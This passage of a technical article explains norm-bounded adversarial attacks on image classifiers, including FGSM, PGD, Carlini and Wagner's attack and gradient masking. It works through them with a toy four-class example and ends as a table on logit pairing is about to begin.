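# Norm-bounded adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the methods of Croce and Hein

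## Finding a small change to an input that alters the predicted class

An image classifier is a function, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier gives it a different one. Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's research groups each reported such inputs around 2013, as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recount in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

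An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. Real attackers might use one to get malware past a filter, but researchers mostly use attacks to test claims that a classifier withstands small changes. They run attacks against the classifier and count the inputs on which the attacks fail. A weak attack fails on inputs where a stronger one would succeed, so it can make a bad classifier look good. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, both at the University of Tübingen when they published their best-known methods, developed many of the standard attacks with their co-authors: FAB, Square Attack, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, which runs the other three together.

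All of these attacks are norm-bounded, meaning they may change any part of the image as long as the total change, measured by a norm, stays below a limit ε.

### The classifier and the two problems

Write an image as a vector x of d numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The classifier computes K scores z_1, ..., z_K, one for each class, and its label is the class with the largest score. These scores are the logits. Most networks then pass them through the softmax function, which produces positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities:

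p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_K))

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the largest logit and the largest probability give the same predicted class. Multiplying every logit by ten also keeps the predicted class the same, but moves the top probability closer to 1.

A toy classifier with three inputs and four classes is small enough to work through by hand. The clean input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) has correct class 1. After a perturbation δ = (δ1, δ2, δ3), the logits are as follows.

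| Class | Logit at x + δ | Logit at x | Probability at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 1.4 + 3δ1 + δ2 + 4δ3 | 1.4 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 1 + 5δ1 + 5δ2 − 5δ3 | 1 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.066 |

The classifier labels the clean input correctly, and class 2 has the second-highest logit. No perturbation can make the classifier predict class 4, because the class 4 logit stays at 0 while the class 1 logit stays at 2.

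There are two ways of turning the search for a harmful δ into an optimisation problem. In the first, the tester fixes a radius ε and looks for any misclassified input within it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pose it essentially like this, with y for the correct class:

maximise L(z(x+δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x+δ in [0,1]^d

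Here L is a loss, a function that should grow as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. The norm constraint defines the L_p ball around x. The box constraint keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the perturbed vector is still an image. Together, the two constraints define the threat model, the set of inputs the attacker may use. A fixed-budget attack of this kind either finds a misclassified input or fails at one chosen ε, so testing ten radii requires ten runs.

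A minimum-norm attack works on a different problem, which has no ε in it:

minimise ‖δ‖_p over δ, subject to max_{l≠y} z_l(x+δ) ≥ z_y(x+δ) and x+δ in [0,1]^d

The attack returns a distance, the size of the perturbation it finds. If that size is 0.067, the input is vulnerable at every ε from 0.067 upwards, so a single run over a test set gives a result for all radii. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, the paper that introduced FAB, Croce and Hein (2020) claim this as the main advantage of the approach. The formulation is also theirs, including the convention that a tie between two logits counts as a misclassification.

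The constraint on the label is hard for an optimiser to handle, so Carlini and Wagner moved it into the objective. They chose a target class t and minimised ‖δ‖_p + c·f(x+δ), where f is at most zero exactly when the classifier outputs t, and they searched for the smallest c at which the attack still worked. If c is too small, the search stays near x and never leaves the correct class, while if c is too large, it reaches the wrong class with a larger perturbation than necessary.

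If one could solve both problems exactly, the fixed-budget attack would succeed if and only if ε was at least the minimum distance found by the minimum-norm attack. Neither problem has a practical exact solution for real networks (the minimum-norm problem is NP-hard), and every attack in use is a heuristic for one of them.

### What each norm permits in an image

For p of 1 or more, the L_p norm of a perturbation is

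‖δ‖_p = (|δ1|^p + ... + |δd|^p)^(1/p)

The L_∞ norm is the limit as p grows, which is simply the largest change to any single value. Under an L_∞ bound the attacker may alter every value in the picture, each by up to ε, and the result tends to look like faint noise over the whole image. The L_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. It allows a little change everywhere or a larger change in one region. The L_1 norm adds up the absolute changes: a budget of 10 pays for ten values going from black to white, or for a thousand values moving by 0.01. L_0 counts the places that differ and ignores by how much, so the attacker may repaint a few pixels in any colour. (It is not strictly a norm, and papers differ on whether to count a colour pixel once or three times.)

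The usual radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets ε = 8/255 for L_∞ and ε = 0.5 for L_2 on CIFAR-10, and ε = 4/255 for L_∞ on ImageNet. The customary L_2 radius on ImageNet is 3. The denominator is 255 because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels.

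An L_2 budget of 0.5 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.009 each (about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale), or it can change a single value by half its range. The L_∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains perturbations with an L_2 norm of 1.74, far outside the L_2 ball of radius 0.5, but excludes some single-pixel changes that the L_2 ball allows. Neither threat model includes the other, so a result in one norm is by itself little evidence about the other.

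One argument for the L_∞ norm comes from how images are measured. A digital sensor rounds brightness to discrete levels, and a classifier should not react to differences around the size of the rounding. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since a viewer also notices how many pixels have changed. Ian Goodfellow gave a different reason in his lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He compared handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and found that L_0, L_1 and L_2 could all put a digit of another class closer to an image than a noisy copy of that image. In the closest pair by L_1, a 7 and a 9, at least one pixel still differed by 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any L_∞ ball around the 7 with a radius below 0.996 excludes that 9.

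Attacks can also use ℓp norms with values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p between 1 and 2 on nine network architectures and four image datasets. To make the results comparable, they set ε separately for each p so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between perturbing few pixels and keeping the perturbation smooth. These measures describe the shape of the perturbation but do not directly measure what a viewer notices.

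### The steepest step and the way back into the ball

Most attacks move through the ball by following the gradient g of the loss, the vector that holds, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. For a small step δ the loss increases by roughly the inner product g1δ1 + ... + gdδd. The best step of a given size depends on how one measures size. Over all δ with L_p norm at most ε, the largest possible value of the inner product is

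ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The L_q norm is the dual of the L_p norm. L_∞ and L_1 are dual to each other, and L_2 is its own dual. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses the same pairing to extend its analysis of linear classifiers to all p ≥ 1.

In L_∞, the best step is ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient. It moves every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the size of the gradient entries. In L_2, the best step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient. In L_1, the best step changes only the value whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, and moves it by the full ε.

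The same formula read backwards gives the distance to a decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie. To make class l overtake the correct class y, the attacker must close the gap between their logits, and the gap closes at a rate set by the difference of their gradients. As Croce and Hein put it in the FAB paper, the distance is therefore

|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖_q

This is exact when the logits are linear in the input and the box constraint does not affect the result. The toy classifier is linear and the logit of its correct class is constant, so only the gradient of the wrong class's logit contributes.

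| Wrong class | Gap | Gradient | L_∞ distance | L_2 distance | L_1 distance in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | (3, 1, 4) | 0.6/8 = 0.075 | 0.6/√26 = 0.118 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1 | (5, 5, −5) | 1/15 = 0.067 | 1/√75 = 0.115 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The box changes one entry. Without it, the smallest L_1 change that reaches class 2 raises only the third input, which has the largest gradient entry, by 0.6/4 = 0.15. But the third input starts at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1, which raises z_2 by 0.4. The remaining 0.2 must come from changing the first input, which raises z_2 by 3 per unit of change. This adds 0.067 to the L_1 norm, for a total of 0.167.

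Class 2 is the runner-up at the clean input, but class 3 is the nearest wrong class in L_∞ and L_2. Its logit starts lower but can rise faster as the input changes. In L_1, class 2 is nearest. An attack that targets only the runner-up can therefore fail. For example, at an L_∞ radius of 0.07, the highest logit any perturbation can give class 2 is 1.4 + 8 × 0.07 = 1.96, just below the 2 required to change the prediction, while δ = (0.07, 0.07, −0.07) raises the class 3 logit to 2.05.

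In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so an attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. When a step leaves the permitted set, projection moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For the L_∞ ball, projection clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Projection onto the box also clips each value separately, so clipping to both ranges gives the exact projection onto their intersection. For the L_2 ball, projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖_2 whenever its norm exceeds ε. Clipping the result to the box keeps it inside the ball, because clipping can only shrink entries of δ, but the resulting point may not be the nearest one that satisfies both constraints.

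Suppose an attack on the toy classifier arrives at δ = (0.09, 0.03, 0.12). Projecting δ onto the L_∞ ball of radius 0.07 gives (0.07, 0.03, 0.07). Projecting it onto the L_2 ball of radius 0.12 shrinks its length from 0.153 to 0.12, giving (0.071, 0.024, 0.094). The L_∞ ball of radius 0.15 already contains δ, so only the box constraint changes it, reducing the third entry to 0.1.

### Why the search needs a surrogate loss

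The attacker wants to maximise the classification error, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Gradient methods cannot maximise this function directly because it is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so its gradient at the clean input is zero. A gradient-based attack therefore needs a surrogate, a function of the logits that changes gradually and increases as the input approaches misclassification.

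The most common surrogate is the cross-entropy loss, which is also the loss most classifiers train on. It is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_K))

Its gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + the sum over all i ≠ y of p_i·∇z_i

A step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the correct class's logit and raises all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. At the clean input of the toy classifier, the loss is 0.719, and the gradients of the class 2 and class 3 logits have weights 0.267 and 0.179.

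The margin loss compares only two logits:

margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

This loss is −0.6 at the clean toy input, the gap to class 2. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. It is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher score than the correct one, which means the attack has worked. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With four classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 = 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction and one above log 4 = 1.39 guarantees a wrong one, but between these values the prediction can be either.

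The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when the classifier gives the correct class a probability close to 1. The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein later removed this dependence with a ratio they named the DLR loss. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen class t, the simplest margin is z_t − z_y.

The choice of surrogate can greatly affect how well an optimiser finds adversarial examples, even between surrogates that describe the same goal exactly. Carlini and Wagner tried seven surrogates on MNIST in their minimum-norm attack, with targets drawn at random. A targeted margin computed from the logits found an adversarial example every time, at an average L_2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but at an average distance of 4.35. The targeted margin succeeded in only 44% of cases when computed from the softmax probabilities,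 although it becomes zero at exactly the same inputs as the logit version.

### Robust accuracy, and what a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point the threat model allows. An input that it misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure. Testers cannot try every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so they report the share of inputs for which their attack found no misclassified point.

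The true robust accuracy can only be equal to or lower than the value measured with an attack. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the perturbed image to the classifier and checking the label and the norm, but a failure may mean either that the norm ball contains no adversarial example or that the attack missed one. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and an attack breaks 400 of them, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a better attack breaks 50 more, the measured value falls to 45%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

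Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. An earlier evaluation found that this defence cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the earlier evaluation had greatly overestimated the defence's robustness because its attacks were too weak.

One can also bound robust accuracy from below by proving, for individual inputs, that no perturbation in the ball changes the label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues left such certificates out of RobustBench, arguing that they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. Their leaderboard therefore lists upper bounds, and it accepts attacks from other researchers that lower them.

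### Whether a small norm means an unchanged picture

The norm ball stands in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing in the picture. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) makes this requirement part of the definition, so a perturbation δ is adversarial only if x+δ has the same true label as x. No tester can compute a true label, so benchmark designers choose an ε that they hope is small enough to never change it.

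Sharif and his co-authors argue that closeness in an L_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because slightly rotating or shifting a small photograph changes nearly every pixel value, yet a person hardly notices. In two such examples that fooled a classifier, the L_2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43 and the L_∞ distance at least 0.87 out of 1. An attacker who stays inside the usual L_p ball never tries such images, and training against attacks within that ball does not protect a classifier from them.

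Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants. One group labelled clean images, another labelled ordinary adversarial examples, and a third labelled images that the researchers had made to mislead people as well as the network, at a comparable distance from the originals.

| Images and distance | Accuracy on clean images | On ordinary adversarial examples | On images made to mislead people |
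|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L_0 result is the most striking, but also the least surprising given that the team made the images by redrawing strokes in a photo editor until one digit became another. The other two rows use larger distances than are usual today. An L_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual radius on CIFAR-10, and an L_∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that at lower thresholds it may be impossible to fool people.

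Later work has tested that concession, and it does not fully hold. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best at the time. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that this classifier got wrong. The people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the clean versions. The study counted an image as valid if two of the four raters named its class or one person did so with high confidence, and 727 of the images were invalid by this rule. Some no longer showed anything clear. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

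There were only three raters, all from the research team. Still, the images were ordinary outputs of a standard attack at a standard radius, which makes the finding stronger than if they had been hand-made exceptions. If the figures are about right, a person would score around 90% on this benchmark, and a model that reached 100% would have to label some images by what they showed before the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect on another robust model, where both the model and human observers took a house for a road after a change within 8/255.

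A modest change is enough to alter the predicted class for most classifiers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured perturbations of 8/255 with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network, and obtained a mean of 0.067. Cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it gave 0.074, and saving it again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. A minority of the perturbations were visible on close inspection, so the word "imperceptible", which older papers use freely, is too strong.

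Muthukumar and colleagues show the limits of a norm bound with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation, each with an L_∞ norm of 240/255, leave it a rose hip, while another perturbation of the same norm turns it into something else. An L_∞ radius therefore cannot separate the perturbations that preserve the object from the one that changes it. They propose to measure how far a perturbation moves the image towards training examples of other classes, relative to the distance at which the class would change, so that blur scores low and a morph into another object scores high. This requires labelled data around each input, and the score depends on which data are available.

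Perceptual measures also have flaws. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, SSIM, an older index of structural similarity in which 1 means identical, was 0.89 for photographs of two different animals but only 0.77 for one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. Distances based on neural networks, such as LPIPS, are also vulnerable to adversarial attack.

Muthukumar and colleagues criticize the L_p norm but grant that it is easy to compute, applies to any task and gives a set onto which one can project efficiently, and they call it a natural starting point. Two laboratories that test the same classifier at the same ε are also testing it on exactly the same set of inputs, which no panel of human raters can offer. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe robustness to small L_p perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. On that view, the L_p ball is a useful test even though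 it leaves out rotations, because a classifier that fails inside the ball is already not robust. Images inside the ball whose content has changed are a problem for the test, and the 2024 study puts those at roughly 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set for a very strong model. That is too many to ignore when comparing models near the top of the table, but far too few to explain why a classifier loses half its accuracy.

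There is also evidence for the "not sufficient" part of that description. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 of the top-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench with human judgements of 1,008 images. The models agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, although the human answers were consistent enough to allow about 86% to 88% agreement. The more robust models showed no sign of agreeing with people more often.

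## Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss

Most papers on robust classifiers run projected gradient descent (PGD) first, and many run no other attack. PGD takes repeated sign-gradient steps to increase the cross-entropy loss and clips the result back into the norm ball after each step. Researchers developed it over about four years, first by greatly reducing the computation that the original search needed, then by using part of the saved computation for extra steps.

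### From a general-purpose optimiser to one gradient step

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L_2 perturbation that gives an image a chosen label t. They used a penalty like the one Carlini and Wagner later chose, but with the constant c on the distance instead of on the label term:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + CE(x+δ, t) over δ, subject to x+δ in [0,1]^d

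Here CE(x+δ, t) is the cross-entropy with t in place of the correct class, so lowering it raises the probability of t. They solved the problem with a version of L-BFGS that respects the box. L-BFGS estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients. They repeated the optimisation for different values of c. This procedure would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

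One of their MNIST networks mislabelled only 1.64% of clean test digits, but the approximation found perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel that reduced the network's accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on 5% of the training digits. Misclassified points therefore lie very close to most images, but in directions that random sampling rarely produces.

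The method was slow, because each image needs many optimiser runs of many gradients each. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇_x CE(x, y))

If the loss is linear in the input, this step increases it as much as any L_∞ step of size ε can, and it requires only one gradient computation. Unlike the L-BFGS search, it increases the loss of the correct class y without targeting a particular wrong class.

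The method came from an argument by Goodfellow and his co-authors that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are linear in their behavior. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. For a linear score w·x with d inputs and weights of average absolute size m, the perturbation ε·sign(w) raises the score by ε·m·d. This increase grows with the size of the image, even though the bound ε on each pixel stays the same. With d = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and every weight equal to 0.05 in absolute value, the score rises by 4.8. Noise of the same size with random signs typically moves the score by about 0.09, because most of the changes cancel.

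With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM produced a 99.9% error rate on a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% on a deeper network. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation. It is fair evidence that networks are close to linear near an image, but they are not linear across the whole ball at the usual radii, since taking more steps improves the attack considerably and would not do so if they were.

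For a linear classifier with two classes FGSM is exact, since the loss depends on one linear score. With more classes it need not be, because usually no single perturbation suits the weights of every wrong class at once. The toy classifier of the previous section shows this. At the clean input its cross-entropy gradient is

0.267·(3, 1, 4) + 0.179·(5, 5, −5) = (1.70, 1.16, 0.17)

Raising the third input raises the class 2 score and lowers the class 3 score. The class 2 term is slightly larger, so the third entry of the gradient is positive. With ε = 0.07, FGSM therefore moves to δ = (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), which raises the loss from 0.72 to 0.96 but leaves the label correct. At the corner (0.07, 0.07, −0.07), where the classifier predicts class 3, the loss is 1.01. A linear estimate from the clean input gives losses of 0.93 and 0.91 for these two corners, respectively, and so ranks them in the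 wrong order.

### Repeating the step, and starting somewhere else

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the sign step several times, with a smaller step size α and a fresh gradient each time:

x_0 = x, x_(k+1) = Clip(x_k + α·sign(∇_x CE(x_k, y)))

Clip projects each iterate onto the ε-ball and the box of valid pixel values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set α to one brightness level and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps at ε = 8. They also tried a targeted version that reduces the cross-entropy for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

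On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest radii. Raising ε barely strengthened the attack until ε reached 32, well beyond the radii in use today. The iterated attack was stronger at every radius below 48. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to FGSM moving every pixel by the full ε, so that a larger radius mostly adds more noise, whereas the iterated attack can produce finer patterns.

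On the toy classifier, however, iteration does not change the result. At the corner (0.07, 0.07, 0.07) the gradient is (2.10, 1.36, 0.47), all positive, so each step leaves the ball and clipping returns the point to the same corner. This corner is a local maximum of the loss within the ball, and any run that starts at the clean input ends there, whatever its step size.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the update rule but started from a random point of the ball, and could repeat the run from several such points. This is the PGD attack in its standard form. (The name says descent because one can describe it as descending the negative loss.)

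Suppose a run on the toy classifier starts at δ = (0.01, 0.03, −0.04). Class 3 now has a higher logit than class 2 (1.4 against 1.3), and the gradient is (1.94, 1.49, −0.35). With α = 0.02, the run moves through (0.03, 0.05, −0.06) and (0.05, 0.07, −0.07) and reaches the misclassified corner (0.07, 0.07, −0.07) on its third step. With the start drawn uniformly from the ball, 36% of runs end at this corner, and the other 64% fail because they end at the correctly classified one. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about 1%.

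Mądry and his co-authors wanted the attack mainly for training. They wrote robust training as a problem with two levels, where θ stands for the weights of the network:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of CE(x+δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but on attacked images instead of clean ones. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the results. By Danskin's theorem, the loss gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss still fell steadily. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to resist that one predictable step but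 showed no robustness to PGD.

PGD may not solve the inner problem well, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. They allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but thought first-order methods would hardly ever find them.

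Their own results show that restarts matter, even on a network trained this way. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a step size of 0.01, robust accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start, 91.8% after 100 steps, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Runs that end with similar losses can still produce different labels, because on some images they end close to a decision boundary and only a few cross it.

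### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the minimum-norm problem and the penalty form of Szegedy's group, and changed most of the parts. The L_2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖x' − x‖_2² + c·f(x') over w, where x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x') − z_t(x'), −κ )

The optimiser works on w, which may take any real value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x' always lies in the box and never needs clipping. Clipping can disturb optimisers that build up momentum, because it moves the current point but keeps the momentum from the unclipped path. The change of variables let the two authors use Adam, a fast optimiser of this kind.

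The function f is a targeted margin loss that stays positive until the target class t scores higher than every other class. With κ = 0, f stops falling once t ties with the highest-scoring other class, and after that only the distance term affects the objective. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the network misclassifies the example by a clear margin. In their comparison of surrogates, the attack took up to 10,000 Adam steps for each value of c and tried 20 values by binary search, which required up to 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. A short PGD run uses 40.

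Losses built from probabilities did badly in that comparison partly because of the constant c. With one surrogate based on the target's softmax probability, the gradient near the clean image was so small that c had to be about a million on average for the search to move at all. The gradient grew quickly away from the clean image, which made c far too large, and the search then moved rapidly towards the target class with little weight on distance. Because the logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, a loss based on a logit margin can use one value of c throughout.

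The penalty form needs adjusting for L_∞, because the norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent lowers that entry until another becomes the largest, and the search then alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold τ, and multiplied τ by 0.9 each time all entries fell below it.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's L_2 attack needed an average distance of 0.17 when it used the easiest target class for each image. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the boundary of a linearised classifier, needed 0.85. On the toy classifier, an ideal run of Carlini and Wagner's attack would try each wrong class and keep class 3, the nearest in L_2.

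PGD can also maximize the margin loss inside a fixed ball. When Mądry's group did this on their CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps, slightly higher than after 20 steps with cross-entropy. The untargeted margin loss also doesn't help on the toy classifier when PGD starts from the clean input. Class 2 is the runner-up there and remains so all the way to (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), where the margin is −0.04. A run targeted at class 3 follows the gradient (5, 5, −5) and succeeds immediately.

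### How the gradient vanishes

Where the margin loss helps a great deal is on networks with very large logits. To see why, recall the gradient of the cross-entropy. The −z_y in the loss contributes −∇z_y, and the logarithm contributes the sum of p_i·∇z_i over all classes:

∇CE = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇z_i

The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the same gradient is also

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i·(∇z_i − ∇z_y)

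Each term of the gradient points towards one wrong class and is weighted by that class's probability p_i, so the weights add up to 1 − p_y. If the correct class has probability 0.999, they add up to 0.001. In exact arithmetic, such small weights would not affect an L_∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds positive values below about 10^−45 to zero. Once every p_i except p_y has rounded to zero, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD stops moving.

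Multiplying all logits by a constant is enough to cause this, and it does not change the classifier's decisions. The following table gives the result for the toy classifier, with sign steps from the clean input and ε = 0.07.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of class 1 at x | Gradient at x | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | (0.97, 0.69, −0.01) | (0.07, 0.07, −0.07), misclassified |
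| 1 | 0.487 | (1.70, 1.16, 0.17) | (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), correct |
| 10 | 0.997 | (0.08, 0.03, 0.10) | (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), correct |
| 1,000 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | at the clean input, correct |

Multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves the classifier exactly as vulnerable as before, but the gap to class 2 becomes 600, and e^(−600) is about 10^−261, far too small for single precision to represent. The random start that worked before now fails too, because its gap is also 600. A start would have to land within about 0.1 of a tie, measured in the original logits, to get a nonzero gradient.

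In the first row, halving the logits brings the probabilities closer together and gives class 3 relatively more weight. That is just enough to make the third entry of the gradient negative, so the first step goes in the right direction. The scale of the logits therefore also affects which wrong class the attack moves toward, well before any number rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits alone made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic, although it does not change the label the classifier gives to any image.

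On the full test set, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD on the unscaled cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. The paper that introduced the network had reported 43.17%, so the zero gradients had evidently not misled its authors, though they would have misled someone who ran only standard PGD on the published network.

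Defensive distillation had produced the same effect on a larger scale. This defence trains the network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, often 100, then resets T to 1 at test time. The network compensates during training by making its logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. In most cases the wrong-class probabilities rounded to zero, and so did the gradient. In the defence's original evaluation, attack success fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, as one would expect if the defence worked by enlarging the logits.

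When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the loss, L-BFGS no longer failed. Their margin attack worked without this change, and distillation only raised the average L_2 distance it needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. However, FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division, which does not fit this account, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

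### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. The simplest cause is logits that are too large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year and circumvented seven.

They distinguished three causes, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines as follows. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input, so every query returns a different gradient. Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that repeatedly run a network on its own previous output, which amounts to one extremely deep network.

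Athalye and colleagues built an attack technique for each cause. If a defence includes a step without a derivative, for instance, the attacker can run the real defence to get the output but use a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages many gradients at the same point. Both are small changes to PGD, but the attacker has to notice that they are needed.

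Masking can occur without any unusual component. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a training penalty that makes the logits of two images similar. Adversarial logit pairing applies it to a clean image and its attacked version, and clean logit pairing applies it to two clean images. A related penalty, logit squeezing, keeps all logits small. Adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Clean logit pairing takes little compute because it needs no attack during training, and it seemed to rival adversarial training on two smaller datasets.

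Mosbach, Andriushchenko, Hein and colleagues (2018) tested these claims in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, using only ordinary PGD at a stronger setting. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3.

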